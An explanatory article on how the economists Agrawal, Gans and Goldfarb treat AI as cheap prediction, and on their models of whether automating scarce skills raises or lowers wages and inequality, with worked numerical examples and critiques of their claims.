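# Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb on generative AI, automation and inequality

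## How the three economists treat language models as prediction machines

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a fall in the cost of prediction. They set out this idea in their book *Prediction Machines* (2018). After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they argued that language models fit the same description. Much of what they have since argued about jobs and pay builds on this idea, including a 2023 claim that automating a scarce skill can raise other workers' pay.

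All three hold posts at the Creative Destruction Lab, a program for young science-based companies that Agrawal founded at the university. The disclosures in their papers also list, between them, book royalties, paid talks, consulting and shares in technology companies. Goldfarb reports no direct conflict of interest, though Microsoft and Meta have been clients of his consulting firm and he has investments in several AI startups. A newer disclosure by Agrawal and Goldfarb lists Agrawal as a board member of Genpact and Sanctuary as of October 2025.

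### Prediction and judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use "prediction" as statisticians do, to mean filling in missing information from data, whether or not it concerns the future. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they give the examples of using past weather to forecast tomorrow's and using a stock of labelled pictures to work out the label for a new one. Translation is also prediction in this sense. Interviewed for the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI* (2024), Agrawal pointed out that pupils learn the rules for getting from English to Spanish and then all the exceptions. Developers of AI systems skip the rules and feed the system thousands of professionally translated documents, and it predicts what a new English sentence would look like in Spanish.

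Goldfarb now boils the book down to three ideas, which he listed in a 2026 podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*:

- AI makes prediction better, faster and cheaper.
- When something gets cheap, people find uses for it that nobody expected. Cheap arithmetic first helped with accounts, and later gave us digital images, mail and music.
- The things people use together with prediction become more valuable. The book names data and judgment.

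Economists call goods that people use together complements. Agrawal gives the example of golf, where people buy more clubs when clubs get cheaper and then want more balls. Human prediction is instead a substitute for machine prediction, so its value falls as machine prediction gets cheaper.

"Judgment" has a narrow meaning here. It is knowing what matters: the value of each possible outcome, and so which action to take. To pin it down, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, start from the textbook formula for a choice under uncertainty. A decision-maker picks the action $x$ that solves

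$$\max_{x} \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ is the unknown state of the world, $s$ is the prediction, $F(\theta \mid s)$ gives the probabilities of the possible states once the prediction is in, and $u(x,\theta)$ is the payoff from taking action $x$ in state $\theta$. Textbooks treat $u$ as known. The three economists don't. In their model somebody has to work it out, at a cost in time and thought, and that work is judgment. A better prediction machine improves $F$ and leaves $u$ where it was.

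Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment, and made-up numbers can illustrate how the machine and the bank divide the work. Suppose the machine predicts a 10 percent chance of fraud. If approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank 500 dollars and refusing an honest customer costs it 20, then approving costs 50 dollars on average and refusing costs 18, so the bank should refuse. But perhaps refused customers tend to leave, and a wrongful refusal really costs 100 dollars. Then refusing costs 90 dollars on average, and the bank should approve, even though the machine's prediction is the same.

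The economists' mathematics supports a more limited claim than the book's third idea, which suggests that cheap prediction raises the value of judgment in all cases. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a person chooses between a safe action that pays $S$ and a risky one that pays $R$ in a good state and $r$ in a bad state. The two states are equally likely, and on average the risk isn't worth taking. A machine that reveals the state with probability $e$ raises the expected payoff from $S$ to $S + \tfrac{e}{2}(R - S)$, because the person can take the risk when they know the state is good.

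Next, Agrawal and colleagues let judgment sometimes uncover a hidden upside or a hidden cost of the risky action. Without prediction people stay with the safe action, and only news of an upside changes what they do. With good prediction they take the risky action more often, and then it is news of a hidden cost that changes their minds. Cheap prediction therefore makes an eye for hidden costs more valuable and an eye for hidden upsides less so. For someone equally good at both, the gain outweighs the loss only if $S - r > 2(R - S)$, that is, if the risky action can lose more than twice what it can win. (The authors' 2025 model divides judgment along a different line.)

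### From the next word to a whole answer

Generating text fits this account of prediction if the text is taken one piece at a time, even though nobody who asks for a letter thinks of it as missing information. When a user asks for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, the model uses what it learned from its training text to assign a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The probability is high for "Dear" and almost zero for "banana". The program draws one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. A name is likely after "Dear", and a comma is likely after the name. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a letter. Agrawal calls ChatGPT a "next-best-word predictor", which accurately describes the mechanism.

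Agrawal counts generating scientific hypotheses as prediction. The machine considers the vast number of ways to combine a field's known facts and ranks the combinations by their chance of success. If that is prediction, then saying that a language model "only" predicts implies no limit on what it can do. Agrawal and colleagues take no position on whether prediction captures the core of human intelligence.

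The three economists wrote about ChatGPT for *Harvard Business Review* in December 2022, within weeks of its release. Two years later, in the same publication, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) argue in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* that tools that write and draw are still prediction engines, and that a company's success with them depends on the data it can get and its judgment. Goldfarb similarly says in the Rotman Insights Hub's *Artificial intelligence will change how we work. Is your workforce ready?* that people decide which predictions the machine should make and what to do with them.

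A Canadian airline's customer-service chatbot gave a traveller wrong advice, and the dispute went to court. The chatbot had predicted a likely-sounding reply, but next-word prediction doesn't guarantee a correct one. The airline had to assess how bad a wrong reply would be and decide whether to let the chatbot answer customers unsupervised. Agrawal, who mentions the case, says that by judgment he means weighing how much harm a mistake would do.

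Goldfarb adds that managers can easily overlook the choice of whose model to use. Builders put their own view of what matters into a model, so a company that picks a vendor hands over part of its judgment. It then has to decide how much to limit the builders' influence, from adding a few guardrails to checking that every output fits its own values. He advises companies to decide what outcomes they want before meeting any vendors, because otherwise "they'll convince you that their outcomes are the ones you want".

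### What the book missed

When the podcast's hosts, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, asked Goldfarb what *Prediction Machines* got wrong, he first named timing, because he had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. The book covered machine translation, but its examples of disruption leaned towards driving and radiology. Self-driving vehicles took much longer than the authors expected, and there are still plenty of radiologists. Agrawal says that in 2018 they had imagined AI gaining such language and coding abilities, but not so soon.

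For three or four years, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb told companies to look through their operations for prediction problems, then find the data and judgment to go with them. Goldfarb now says that people don't think about using AI that way, an admission that matters more for the prediction-machine frame than his other one. Someone who wants a contract summarised just asks the model, because its builder has already turned language in general into a prediction problem. Goldfarb thinks the neglected idea about unexpected uses may have been the biggest of the three.

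Some of the advice about data has also held up better than the rest. Goldfarb says that in the first stage of training a large model, one body of text is about as good as another, and builders simply need more of it. Data still seem to matter to the AI companies in the later stages. Whether an ordinary company needs its own data depends on how much it is willing to leave to the vendor. Fradkin thinks training a weaker model on a company's own data has mostly been a worse choice so far than using the best model on the market. The book's third idea therefore depends mostly on judgment.

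### Whether a machine can predict judgment

But judgment looks learnable too. A machine that has watched enough people make enough choices can predict what they would choose next. Agrawal and colleagues saw this early, and they describe how it would happen at the end of *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. When a person spots a hidden cost and overrides the machine, the override becomes data. After enough overrides, the machine can infer when such costs arise. A firm could speed this up by having the machine offer more predictions for people to react to. They also saw obstacles. Some events, such as presidential elections, are too rare to learn from, and some people will keep their data private. Workers who suspect that they are training their replacements have a reason to sabotage the training.

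Goldfarb remembers the economist Andrea Prat as a source of the objection, but in print Prat took the opposite view. Prat (2019) wrote in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* that judgment is "an intrinsically different problem" that no analysis of big data can solve. An admissions office can train a machine on past students and get a reasonably good forecast of an applicant's grades, but the office still won't know how admitting people with high grades affects the university over decades. People also adapt, as when fraudsters study the fraud detector or applicants study the admissions rules, and there are no data on behaviour that hasn't happened yet. These are real limits, but a human admissions officer has no data from the future either. Fradkin made much the same reply when Goldfarb pointed out that we can't observe what would have happened otherwise. Goldfarb agreed, and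 said he suspects that language models build some kind of model of the world from their training text.

By 2026, Goldfarb concedes most of the objection. He accepts that with enough data a machine can in principle learn to predict judgment, and that people then move up to choices it cannot yet make. But he maintains that goals are largely implicit and that they change. He describes a man at a big healthcare organisation who used to build AI tools and now hears from 20 or more sellers a week and picks one or two. The man knows which decisions his colleagues insist on keeping, who has the power to resist a change, and who lacks that power but would be miserable. Goldfarb thinks an AI could in principle learn all this, but not for a long time.

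Goldfarb also argues that someone must decide how much an error matters. Benzell gave the example of a machine that sees a street full of umbrellas and infers rain, when the umbrellas belong to protesters. Goldfarb called that a failure of prediction. Judgment comes in afterwards. If the sprinkler stays off and the plants die, the owner must decide whether to pay for a better forecast or run the sprinkler anyway. Someone must make such decisions even when the machine is far better than any person, since a system that is right 99.99 percent of the time may call for different precautions from one that is right 99.9999 percent. Fradkin answered that the model may already contain that judgment too. In that case, Goldfarb said, it is the judgment of the people who built the model, and they remain responsible for it.

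This defence works better for whose goals count than for who earns a living by working out what those goals require. As long as machines serve people, what people want remains the standard, and Goldfarb's argument there is strong. But the book made an economic claim, that the judgment people supply becomes more valuable. A patient's wishes still matter after a machine has learned to guess them, but the nurse who used to guess them may be paid less for that skill. Goldfarb offers a forecast of when this might happen, but no reason in principle why it couldn't. And if the judgment that remains belongs to the builders, it belongs to a small number of people whose power, as he says himself, AI multiplies.

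The line between prediction and judgment can also move. Agrawal and colleagues define judgment negatively, as "an intervention that cannot be described", and accept that whatever people can describe might become part of prediction. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* simply assumes that only humans can exercise judgment, so Agrawal was restating a premise of the models when he said in 2024 that "only people have judgment". Driving, translation and forming hypotheses each came to count as prediction once machines could do them. Because any number of other tasks could be reclassified in the same way, the framework cannot be used to predict how much paid work will be left for people.

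### Automation, augmentation and the skill premium

How a machine affects workers depends largely on whether it takes over their task or helps them with it. *Automation* means a machine doing a task that a person used to do. *Augmentation* means a machine making a person more productive or able to do something new. One tool can do both. The spreadsheet took over the recalculation that bookkeepers had done by hand, and it made accountants and analysts far more productive. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) write in *The Turing Transformation* that the same technology can automate one person's work and augment another's, and that it is often hard to tell which of the two a given technology does.

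The *skill premium* is the extra pay that a scarce skill earns over ordinary work. Agrawal recalls that accounting students once practised by adding all the numbers on a page of the phone book. Spreadsheets made that skill nearly worthless, yet there are still lots of accountants, who now decide what to calculate and what to do with the answer. The accountants in his story kept their jobs, but whether they could also keep the extra pay would depend on how many other people could do the remaining work.

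## Why automating a scarce skill could raise other workers' pay

In 2023, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb generalized from that question about accountants. They argued that when a machine takes over a scarce skill, people who never had that skill may get better-paid work. They call this the *Turing Transformation*, in response to the *Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson's term for the danger that human-like AI replaces workers and concentrates wealth and power.

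### The view they oppose

Both names refer to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test whether a machine is intelligent by seeing if people can tell its answers from a human's. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that researchers have pursued imitation ever since, and that success would weaken workers' bargaining position. A firm has to share its income with a worker it can't do without. Often it needs the worker for what they know, and nobody can buy the knowledge in another person's head. Once a machine has learned the same thing, its owner can copy the knowledge, sell it or combine it with other people's, and the worker can no longer insist on a share.

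Brynjolfsson accepts that income could still be widely shared in a fully automated economy. But the people living on that income would have little power to stop someone from changing the arrangement. Because wealth also brings political influence, they might have no way to improve their position later. He wants to remove incentives that favour replacing people, not slow AI down. One such incentive in 2021 was the gap between the top US federal tax rates on wages (37 percent) and on long-term capital gains (20 percent). He also wants researchers to aim at things no human can do alone.

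Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, makes a similar recommendation with Johnson in *Rebalancing AI* (2023). They want governments to steer AI towards tools that help workers and create new tasks for them, for instance by taxing labour and software equally and by funding research on such tools. They distinguish output per worker from what one more worker would add, which is what gives a firm a reason to hire. A shop that replaces nine of its ten cashiers with self-checkout kiosks sells about ten times as much per cashier, but it has no new reason to hire another one. Automation can therefore raise productivity, as usually measured, without raising the demand for workers.

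In *Do we want less automation?*, a short article in *Science* in July 2023, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb replied that automation and augmentation "are not polar opposites", and that AI might let lower-wage workers perform at levels that used to take years of education and experience. The Brookings Institution had published the longer version, "The Turing Transformation", as a policy brief in June, and the National Bureau of Economic Research reissued it in October. In it, Agrawal and colleagues argue that the effect on inequality depends mostly on whose skill the machine replaces. As evidence that AI may be aimed at well-paid workers, they cite the economist Michael Webb's finding that the most common verbs in machine-learning patents, such as "predict" and "classify", are also common in descriptions of high-wage work.

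### A model with two tasks

To show that automation can help most workers, the three economists took a model that Acemoglu had published in 2021 and changed the number of workers. A firm needs two tasks, and its output is

$$Y = \min\{y_1, y_2\}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the amounts of each task. Extra work on one task is useless without matching work on the other. Anyone can do task 2, at a rate of one unit an hour. Only a skilled worker can do task 1 at that rate, and everyone else is so slow at it that no firm would hire them for the job. There are $N$ workers (the paper writes $\alpha$) for each skilled one. Each has two hours to sell and could earn $w$ per hour in self-employment.

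Suppose $N = 3$ and $w = 0.3$. The skilled worker spends an hour on each task and produces 1. Her pay is between 0.6, which she could earn outside the sector, and 1, which is everything she produces. The scarcer her skill, the closer her pay is to 1. The other two workers each earn 0.6 outside the sector.

The firm could instead put her on task 1 full time and hire someone else for task 2. But splitting a job between workers loses a share $\beta$ of the output, because they have to coordinate and neither learns from doing both tasks. With $\beta = 0.4$, the pair would produce 1.2, the same as the two could earn outside the firm. The firm therefore has the skilled worker do both tasks.

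Now an AI arrives that does task 1 at a cost of $c = 0.25$ per unit. Every worker can spend both hours on task 2. The job is still split, this time between a person and a machine, so each worker's output is 1.2 rather than 2, and the AI that goes with it costs 0.3. If firms compete for workers until they have no profit left, each worker earns

$$2(1-\beta)(1-c) = 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.9$$

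Pay for the two workers without the skill rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If the skilled worker was earning the full 1, her pay falls by a tenth, to 0.9.

In Acemoglu's original version, $N = 1$, so every worker is skilled and there are no unskilled workers to bring in. The same AI would then cut the most a worker can earn from 1 to 0.9, a case Agrawal and colleagues identify with the Turing Trap. They reckon firms wouldn't adopt the AI, because it would leave less to share. But a firm could threaten to adopt it, and the threat alone can push skilled pay down. Brynjolfsson's worry about bargaining power can therefore apply in the model even when firms don't adopt the AI.

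Two of the paper's claims for the $N = 3$ case are a little too strong. The first is that wages in the sector rise, here from at most 1 to 2.7. The two newcomers were already earning 1.2 between them elsewhere, so total pay rises from at most 2.2 to 2.7, which is still a clear gain. The second is that the skill premium disappears. A skilled worker who does both tasks herself still produces 1 without AI, so a firm should be willing to pay her up to 1. If she is paid 1, the premium only shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. The economists chose not to model the bargaining that would decide her wage.

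The price of AI matters a great deal, as the example shows when only $c$ changes:

| Price of AI ($c$) | Pay of a worker using AI | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.08 | Everyone, including the skilled worker |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | The other workers; the skilled worker may lose |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | Nobody |

### The conditions behind the result

Workers get the whole 0.9 because firms run out of workers. If many other people could also do task 2 and would accept 0.6, firms would pay 0.6. Agrawal and colleagues disagree with Acemoglu mainly on this point. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine an AI that lets "any kid with a screwdriver" maintain aircraft, a job in which trained US mechanics earn a median of 79,000 dollars. They expect pay to fall even if airlines hire more mechanics, because airlines won't pay for training that the job no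 longer requires. Agrawal and colleagues would point out that the kid may now earn more than before. Both can happen at once, as in the example at $c = 0.25$. How far the old wage falls depends on how many people can do the remaining work.

Customers also have to buy the extra output. In the example, production rises from 1 to 3.6, and the economists hold the price fixed. If selling that much more pushed the price down by a third, a worker's 0.9 would be worth 0.6 again. Customers would gain from the lower price, but the newcomers would be no better off than if they had stayed where they were.

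Task 2 has to remain human work, because an AI that could do both tasks cheaply would send all three workers back to self-employment. The economists also assume that everyone is equally good at task 2, so automating task 1 can only narrow the gap between workers. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) drops that assumption and finds that automating one task can narrow or widen the gap, depending on whether workers who are good at one task tend to be good at the other, and on how capable the machine is. Suppose a worker's output is her score on task 1 times her score on task 2. A worker with scores of 4 and 4 produces 16, and one with 2 and 2 produces 4. A machine that scores 4 on task 1 raises the weaker worker's output to 8 and halves the ratio between them. But if one worker scores 4 and 2 and the other 2 and 4, both start at 8, and the same machine creates a gap by raising only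 the second worker's output, to 16.

Finally, the price of the AI has to be close to what it costs to run. A company with no competitors could raise $c$ to just under 0.5 and keep nearly all the gain. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that AI's owners might have enough market power to leave even the most likely winners no better off, but they don't model this.

In Jackson and Kanik's (2026) model, from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, a monopoly has a more mixed effect. A high price for AI slows its spread, so the workers it replaces lose less, the engineers who build it gain less, and the economy produces less than it could. With competition, the replaced workers' pay falls in absolute terms because it follows the falling price of AI. Pay for nurses and managers, whom AI helps without replacing, grows in line with the economy, and the builders' pay grows faster still. Jackson and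 Kanik's examples of replaceable workers include customer service staff and translators, and nobody in their model enters a better job because AI supplies a missing skill. Their results therefore look more like the Trap than the Transformation.

### Medicine and a landscaper's email

Agrawal and colleagues apply the model to taxi drivers and call centres, where evidence on pay and productivity already exists, but medicine is their most ambitious case. Task 1 is diagnosis, a form of prediction and perhaps the central skill that sets doctors apart. Task 2 is the rest of medicine, such as daily care and helping patients cope with the stress of illness. In 2021 the United States had about 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons, with a median income above 200,000 dollars, and 3 million for registered nurses. That makes $N$ about 5, even before counting pharmacists and paramedics. The economists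 say an AI that diagnoses well would probably hurt many doctors and could give other medical workers better careers "and possibly wages".

Nursing meets some of the conditions well. It takes years to learn, so hospitals couldn't fill the new jobs with just anyone, and it includes physical work, such as changing dressings, that a language model can't do. But the paper's model assumes that anyone may take up the work as soon as the AI is available. In medicine, the law limits who may diagnose and prescribe, and doctors have reason to defend the current rules.

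Writing is a more ordinary example. A British landscaper with poor literacy had drafted a message to a client: "Sally I am starts work at yours monday from dave". His mentor ran it through OpenAI's software, which returned a courteous, correctly punctuated email. Writing is task 1 here, and task 2 is landscaping, or any other work that someone can do well but can't write about. The software removed an obstacle for him, but it would do the same for every other landscaper who writes badly, so a good email will soon no longer help anyone win a job. Agrawal and colleagues expect that the change may lower the wages of people who write for a living.

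Translation follows the same pattern, with selling as task 2. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found in 2019 that machine translation raised eBay sellers' exports by 17.5 percent. The sellers lost no work to the machine, because most of them had never been able to translate.

### Computers and the internet

Augmentation can hurt ordinary workers, and Agrawal and colleagues give computers and the internet as examples. Computers store and process information in ways no person can, and the internet carries it between millions of devices, so both count as augmentation by the usual definition. Yet the people who gained most were already doing well. Computers made educated workers better at solving problems and persuading others, while clerks, bookkeepers and factory workers lost routine work. Middle-wage jobs shrank while high- and low-wage jobs grew. The internet was most useful to people who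 were good at interpreting information and acting on it, and research by Goldfarb and two colleagues found that wage gains went to places that were already rich.

The computer example is weak because the workers who were harmed lost their jobs to automation. Acemoglu and colleagues describe traditional computing as almost perfectly suited to automating routine tasks, so they can claim the same history as evidence for their side. Agrawal and colleagues anticipate this objection and treat the blurred line between automation and augmentation as support for their view that the categories don't help. That is a fair reply, but it means they can't also use computers to show that augmentation is the more dangerous of the two, and the internet is a better example for that.

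### Which improvements in AI raise pay

In *The Turing Valley* (2024, revised July 2026), Ide and Talamàs use a mathematical model to work out when better AI raises wages. In their model, work is a stream of problems that each take two kinds of knowledge. The AI has more of one kind than people do and less of the other. Nobody can tell in advance who could solve a given problem, so the AI tries first and passes its failures to a person. Because computing power is plentiful and human time is scarce, the person collects the gains from working together. The wage therefore equals the probability that a person solves a problem the AI has failed to solve.

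In an example with 100 problems, using proportions from a proof by Ide and Talamàs, the AI and the person can both solve 10, only the AI can solve 30, only the person can solve 20, and neither can solve the other 40. The AI passes 60 problems to the person, who solves 20 of them, so the wage is 20/60, or 0.33. If the AI improves where it is already strong and learns to solve 10 of the 40 problems that neither could solve, the person receives 50 and still solves 20, which raises the wage to 0.40. In the model, this kind of progress always raises the wage, which supports Brynjolfsson's advice to build AI that does what people can't.

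When AI improves at problems where people have the lead, the effect on wages is less predictable. The AI now takes some problems that the person used to solve, along with some hopeless ones that wasted the person's time. If it takes 4 of the person's 20 and 12 of the hopeless 40, the person solves 16 out of 44 and the wage rises to 0.36. If it takes 5 and 8 instead, the person solves 15 out of 47 and the wage falls to 0.32. The wage rises if the AI takes a larger share of the hopeless problems than of the ones the person could solve. More human-like AI can therefore raise pay even while it leaves people less to do.

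Automation can raise the wage only if the person and the machine can't fully combine what they know. If they can, they were already solving together the problems that neither could solve alone, and an AI that can work without the person's knowledge is certain to lower the wage.

When the AI solves a problem that nobody could solve before, Ide and Talamàs call the change neither automation nor augmentation, because no worker was doing the task and none is needed afterwards. Pay still rises because people waste less time. Their model supports Agrawal and colleagues' argument that the two labels are a poor guide to wages. It is of little use for studying inequality among workers, though, because it assumes they all have the same knowledge. If computing power were scarce, the gains from working together would go to its owners.

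### Whether policy can tell the two apart

Brynjolfsson concedes much of this. He thinks officials are unlikely to be able to define in advance which technologies augment people, and he says most technologies both augment and automate to some degree. He therefore proposes broad incentives, much as a carbon tax rewards any way of cutting emissions. In the two-task model, a wage subsidy, which he also suggests, would leave the price of AI, $c$, unchanged, but a heavier tax on software would raise it. If $c$ rose from 0.25 to 0.35, the newcomers' pay would fall from 0.9 to 0.78.

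Acemoglu and colleagues propose five narrower types of technology: those that speed up workers, speed up machines, automate tasks, let less expert workers do experts' tasks, or create new tasks. In their view, only the last type is unambiguously good for workers, because nobody already holds the new jobs. The Turing Transformation mostly fits the fourth type, which they call "expertise-leveling" and rate as ambiguous because newcomers gain and established experts may lose. They also say that most real technologies mix several types.

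In *wtf is pro worker ai*, Gans replies that teachers level expertise too. People who could read once earned a premium, which universal schooling took away, but nobody calls schooling bad for workers. Under their definition, pro-worker technology should expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable. Gans finds this paradoxical, since expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and spreading it makes it less scarce. He wants policy to start from a specific market failure, as it did with pollution. Goldfarb also thinks the line is hard to draw for policy, according to the notes to his Justified Posteriors interview.

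The comparison with schooling is good, but it doesn't refute Acemoglu and colleagues, who claim only that some people lose from levelling. Gans concedes that workers' total income could fall. The other side can also point to market failures. Brynjolfsson cites the tax gap and the harm that job losses do to families and towns, which employers don't bear.

Agrawal and colleagues have a version of the same problem. They advise engineers to find the skills that bring outsized incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from them. Engineers can easily look up who earns a lot, but they would have to forecast demand, the price of AI and the number of people able to do the remaining work to know whether anyone else would gain. An official who could forecast all that could probably sort the technologies as well.

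## Why better AI could widen the gap again

The model behind the Turing Transformation assumes that everyone is equally good at the work left to people. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) drop that assumption in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. They argue that people who use AI still differ in judgment, and that better AI will eventually reward those differences. They expect inequality to fall at first and then rise.

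### A worker who keeps improving something

The title borrows Steve Jobs's description of the computer. In the model, a worker improves a piece of work one step at a time. For example, a product designer notices that a bracket could be lighter, redraws it, and decides whether the new version is useful. Noticing takes *opportunity judgment*, the ability to see that something could be started or improved. Redrawing takes *implementation skill*, the ability to carry out an improvement once someone has identified it. Deciding whether the new version is useful takes *payoff judgment*, which means knowing which action to take once the situation is known. The process ends when the designer can't think of anything else to improve.

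A *cognitive tool* improves the result of mental work and reduces the effort it takes. Such tools replace implementation skill and make opportunity judgment more valuable. Design software, for example, does much of the redrawing, so it helps a designer who draws badly more than one who draws well. It also reduces the effort needed for each further improvement, which most helps a designer who keeps finding things to improve.

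AI's effect on the value of payoff judgment is less certain. A correct diagnosis is useless to a doctor who doesn't know how to treat the disease, so a diagnostic AI should be most useful to doctors who do. But doctors with an AI also put less effort into diagnosing. If they cut back so much that the final diagnosis is right less often, the AI is less useful to the doctors who know most about treatment. The three economists used to call payoff judgment simply "judgment", and they were surer in *Prediction Machines* than in their 2025 model that AI makes it more valuable.

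To get a forecast, Agrawal and colleagues assume that effort $e$ costs the worker $e$ and brings success with probability $\sqrt{se+\theta}$. Once the worker has chosen the best amount of effort, the expected value of the whole process is

$$V(\theta)=\Gamma\left[\frac{\alpha^2\Delta^2 s}{4}+\frac{\theta}{s}\right],\qquad \Gamma=\frac{\gamma_0}{1-\delta\gamma}$$

- $\theta$ is the quality of the tool, with 0 meaning no tool.
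- $s$ is implementation skill, between 0 and 1.
- $\Delta$ is the value of a successful improvement, and $\alpha$, payoff judgment, is the chance that the worker can extract that value.
- $\Gamma$ measures opportunity judgment. It depends on the chance of spotting a first opportunity ($\gamma_0$), the chance of spotting each later one ($\gamma$), and the weight the worker gives to the next period compared with this one ($\delta$).

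The first term in the brackets is what the worker gets from each opportunity without the tool, and the second is what the tool adds. This addition is larger for less skilled workers because they need more effort to reach the same result, and the tool saves them that effort.

### Two gaps that move in opposite directions

Suppose $\alpha^2\Delta^2/4 = 0.8$ for everyone. Two workers are equally good at spotting opportunities ($\Gamma = 1$), but one has skill 1 and the other 0.5. Without a tool, their values are 0.8 and 0.4. A tool of quality 0.2 raises them to 1.0 and 0.8, so the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

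Suppose two workers have the same skill, $s = 1$, but different opportunity judgment. If neither discounts the future, a worker who spots the next opportunity half the time has $\Gamma = 1$, and one who spots it two-thirds of the time has $\Gamma = 2$. Their values are 0.8 and 1.6 without the tool and 1.0 and 2.0 with it. The gap widens from 0.8 to 1.0, but the better worker still gets twice as much as the other. Because $\Gamma$ multiplies each worker's whole value, a better tool cannot change that ratio.

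In a workforce where people differ in both respects, the overall result depends on which differences are larger. If skill and opportunity judgment are unrelated and $A$ stands for $\alpha^2\Delta^2/4$, the variance of $V$, a standard measure of spread, is

$$\text{Var}(V)=\text{Var}(V)_{\theta=0}+2A\theta\left(E[\Gamma^2]-E[\Gamma]^2E[s]E[1/s]\right)+\theta^2\,\text{Var}(\Gamma/s)$$

where $E$ means the average over all workers. The last term is positive and takes over once $\theta$ is large enough. Inequality falls first only if the middle term is negative, which requires

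$$\frac{E[\Gamma^2]}{E[\Gamma]^2}<E[s]\,E[1/s]$$

Each side equals 1 when workers don't differ. The left side grows with the spread of opportunity judgment and the right side with the spread of skill, so the gap narrows at first only if skill varies enough compared with opportunity judgment. Otherwise, the gap widens from the start.

An example with four workers shows the pattern. Two have skill 1 and two have skill 0.5. In each pair, one worker has $\Gamma = 0.75$ and the other has $\Gamma = 1.25$. The left side of the condition is then 1.06 and the right side is 1.13.

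| Tool quality ($\theta$) | Average value | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.255 | 42% |
| 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.243 | 31% |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.247 | 27% |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.400 | 25% |

The absolute gap, in the third column, falls and then rises, while the relative gap falls throughout. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can move in opposite directions, but their forecast of a fall and then a rise refers to the absolute gap. Economists usually measure wage inequality in ratios, such as the pay of the top tenth of workers against that of the bottom tenth, and by that kind of measure inequality among these four workers never rises again.

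### How much weight the formula can bear

The last row of the table needs a separate calculation because the formula holds only while every worker makes some effort. At the best level of effort, the chance of success is $\alpha\Delta s/2$, whatever the tool's quality, and effort stays above zero only if $\theta$ is smaller than the square of that chance. In the example, the less skilled workers reach zero effort at $\theta = 0.2$. At $\theta = 1$, a worker who still made an effort would need a probability of success above 1, which is impossible. Yet the paper uses the formula at $\theta = 1$ to show that inequality is rising.

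Once the less skilled workers leave everything to the tool, each opportunity is worth $\alpha\Delta\sqrt{\theta}$ to them, and the figures for $\theta = 0.8$ use this value. With this correction, the gap still falls and then rises when workers differ in opportunity judgment. The paper also forecasts a rise when workers differ only in skill, but the correction removes it. In that case, the formula gives the less skilled worker negative effort, which lets them overtake the more skilled one at $\theta = 0.4$ in the two-worker example. If effort can't go below zero, the gap closes and stays closed.

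A bigger difficulty is that the tool doesn't change what anyone produces as long as the formula holds. The chance of success stays the same, so the whole gain in $V$ is saved effort. The paper treats $V$ as a guide to wages, but an employer who pays for results would have no reason to change anyone's pay. The interpretation works better for freelancers, who can sell the time they save. The model also has no market in which firms compete for workers, so it leaves out the supply and demand that determined pay in the 2023 model.

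The general argument, which requires fewer assumptions than the formula, is that anything that makes improvements easier to make is worth more to people who find more of them. Agrawal and colleagues cite research by Teodoridis on what happened when scientists got access to the machine vision in Microsoft's Kinect, a cheap gaming device. Specialists in machine vision published less, while generalists who could see new uses for it did better. In a separate model in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, inequality also often falls and then rises as a technology improves.

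The economists use their model to explain why computers widened pay gaps while AI has so far mostly narrowed differences within workplaces. They suggest that AI is still in the first phase, and that either computers have already reached the second or workers' judgment varied so much that computers widened gaps from the start. The latter explanation is awkward because that condition depends on the workers, not the tool, so if their judgment varied too much for computers to narrow the gap, AI shouldn't narrow it either. The former implies an earlier period when computers made workers more equal, but the economists don't identify one.

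### A magazine article and its replacement evidence

A month before the paper appeared, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) published a version of its argument without the mathematics, *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *Finance & Development*. They ask readers to imagine an island of millions of geniuses who do computer work for modest wages. They say AI will narrow the gap between workers who differ mainly in prediction and widen it between those who differ in judgment. Among countries, call-centre wages might rise in India relative to the United States, while more research might move to America, where many of the best scientists already work. The economists want governments to teach complex decision-making, make it easier for talented people to move, and spread the capacity to build AI.

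Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb cited a study of call-centre agents, in which novices gained most, as evidence that AI can narrow the gap. As evidence that it can widen the gap, they relied on a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, who reported that AI had raised the output of the top tenth of scientists by 81 percent and done little for the weakest. He attributed the difference to the top scientists' judgment about which of the AI's suggestions to pursue. But MIT said that it had no confidence in the research and that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. The magazine's editors removed the references to it on 16 June 2025. The updated *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* uses a student debating competition as evidence for the same argument.

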